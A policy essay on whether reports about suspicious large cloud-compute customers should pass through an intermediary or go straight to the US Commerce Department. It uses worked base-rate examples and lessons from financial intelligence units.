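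That control also makes it less risky to ask the customer for an explanation. A bank is not allowed to tell the baker about its report, because he could empty his account. A cloud provider that asks the Singapore company about an unfamiliar shareholder can still switch off the chips if the answer is poor. The 2024 proposal listed contacting the customer as a possible response to a warning sign. Doing so would clear many innocent companies with little effort. The provider should not do it when it suspects a hostile government, which would learn that it had been noticed.

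### Ten customers of concern among 10,000

Suppose that providers have 10,000 large customers and that 10 of them are a real cause for concern. A first filter catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces about 508 flags, of which 8 are right and 500 wrong, and misses two customers. (All these numbers are invented, including the 10. If 100 customers were of concern, 80 of 575 flags would be right.)

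People could review all 508. At 20 hours for each, the work would keep about six analysts busy for a year.

The review would still leave many mistakes. Suppose the analysts clear 95% of the innocent companies and correctly flag 90% of the others. They would then send the regulator about 32 names, of which 25 would be innocent companies and 7 would not. If the regulator received only the conclusion "of concern", it couldn't tell which were which. It might stop the Singapore company's research because an analyst had confused two investors with similar names.

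So when the intermediary names a company to the regulator, it should also report what its analysts found, how sure they are and what they could not establish. The regulator should then be able to ask for the underlying records about that company. This would give up the most protective kind of buffer, in which the recipient sees only conclusions, but only for about 32 of the 10,000 customers.

Nobody could judge the intermediary by its yearly results either. With ten customers of concern a year, a filter that catches 80% in the long run would catch all ten about one year in nine, and six or fewer about one year in eight. A government might praise the staff one year and replace them the next because of luck alone.

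### Design choices

The law should let only the intermediary's own analysts search the full store, because access can otherwise spread widely, as it has at FinCEN. A yes-or-no query system would need to make agencies give reasons for their queries and limit how many they submit, because an agency could otherwise check all 10,000 customers within hours. The coded lists that European units exchange would give little protection, because anyone with a list of AI companies could run it through the same formula and compare the results.

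Canada has the best model for deciding when to disclose information. Its financial intelligence unit may disclose only once it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and must then do so. A similar test would stop an intermediary for cloud compute from reporting every customer with a Chinese surname to be safe, and from withholding an awkward case. The test would work only if the law first defined the misuse it covers. Parliament or Congress should write that definition, because analysts who have to invent one will probably change it as politics shift.

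Each review also needs a deadline. Fifteen days would fit the time that the 2024 proposal gave providers to report a training run. If analysts hadn't finished by then, the file would go to the regulator automatically, marked as unreviewed. The regulator would therefore notice a backlog within weeks, whereas Germany's second backlog grew for more than two years before the finance ministry found out about it. An overloaded intermediary would stop filtering cases, but they would still reach the regulator. With about ten flags a week, overload should not happen often.

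Analysts need outside data from the first day. Germany's unit had to start sorting reports without proper access to police data. For compute, the useful records include export blacklists, company ownership and chip sales. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, according to a government statement quoted by ABC News. An intermediary that couldn't see chip makers' lists might have kept treating Megaspeed as an ordinary customer. Intelligence about foreign companies would help too, but governments will share it only with staff with security clearance, so a purely private body would be a poor choice.

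The intermediary should record every decision to withhold a file, and outside auditors should reopen a random sample of the withheld files. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether an analyst chose to withhold a file or never opened it, as is the case in the Netherlands. Auditors could check whether the analysts followed their own rules and whether two analysts would reach the same decision on the same file.

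But a random sample could not measure how many dangerous customers the intermediary misses, because there are too few of them. In the example, the intermediary withholds about 9,970 files, and only about three matter. A sample of 500 would have about a one in seven chance of including any of those three. Auditors could instead create fictitious customers with hidden owners or orders split into smaller ones, and see how many the intermediary catches. If it caught 40 out of 50, it would probably catch between two thirds and nine tenths of such customers overall. The test would not show whether the intermediary catches tricks that the auditors hadn't thought of.

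Regulators should have to report back on every case they receive. The Swiss unit knew the status of only about half of its recent cases, and a compute intermediary would have too few cases to go without feedback on half of them. German prosecutors have to respond, but their usual answer, that they dropped the case, doesn't show whether the report was useful. The regulator should therefore classify each case using categories agreed in advance, such as "false alarm", "already known" and "led to a licence refusal".

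Finally, a provider that sees an attack in progress can't wait for a review. It should be able to alert the regulator directly, send the intermediary a copy and suspend the customer for a few days. Britain's unit already sends requests for a defence to investigators at once while the bank holds the transaction. A suspension would do limited harm to most legitimate customers, because they can usually resume training from the last saved version of the model.

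An emergency route can also be used to bypass the intermediary, as Canada's emergency powers were used to bypass its unit in 2022. A compute law could reduce this risk by ending each suspension automatically after a few days and requiring a judge to review every use of the route afterwards.

### The case for reporting straight to the regulator

With so few large customers, an intermediary may not be worth having. Commerce could hire the six analysts itself. Information would then reach the people who can act on it without an extra step, and Congress would know whom to blame if they missed something. With an intermediary, Commerce could say that nobody had told it, much as Germany's finance ministry did about the backlog.

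The rules now in force also suggest that officials need more than conclusions. Under the November 2026 rule, Commerce decides on licences case by case, which it can hardly do from someone else's one-word conclusion. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to learn more about AI from the checks so that it could regulate it better, and officials who saw only conclusions would learn very little.

The Megaspeed case is a reason not to expect too much from direct reporting. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid upsetting relations with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*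 (2026) notes that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, although Commerce issued it.

An intermediary could not have fixed this, because the government would still have decided whether to restrict exports. It might have recorded a dated warning, which would have made a delay harder to explain. To issue such a warning, its head would need the protection against dismissal that the Egmont Group now requires for financial intelligence units, though that protection would also make a bad head harder to remove.

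For providers in the United States, direct reporting to a small team at Commerce therefore looks like the better starting point. The team could add up a customer's use across providers just as well as an intermediary could, if the law kept other agencies out of its files. Commerce already handles trade secrets in licence applications, so the sensitivity of the data isn't a decisive objection.

A separate body makes more sense when several countries are involved. A data center operator in Malaysia may not want to send its customers' records to the US Commerce Department, and privacy law may prevent a European provider from doing so. Both might agree to send usage totals to a body that no single government controls. Setting one up would take time. The Egmont Group's members had a shared interest in exchanging information, and it still took nine years to grow from about a dozen agencies to 94.
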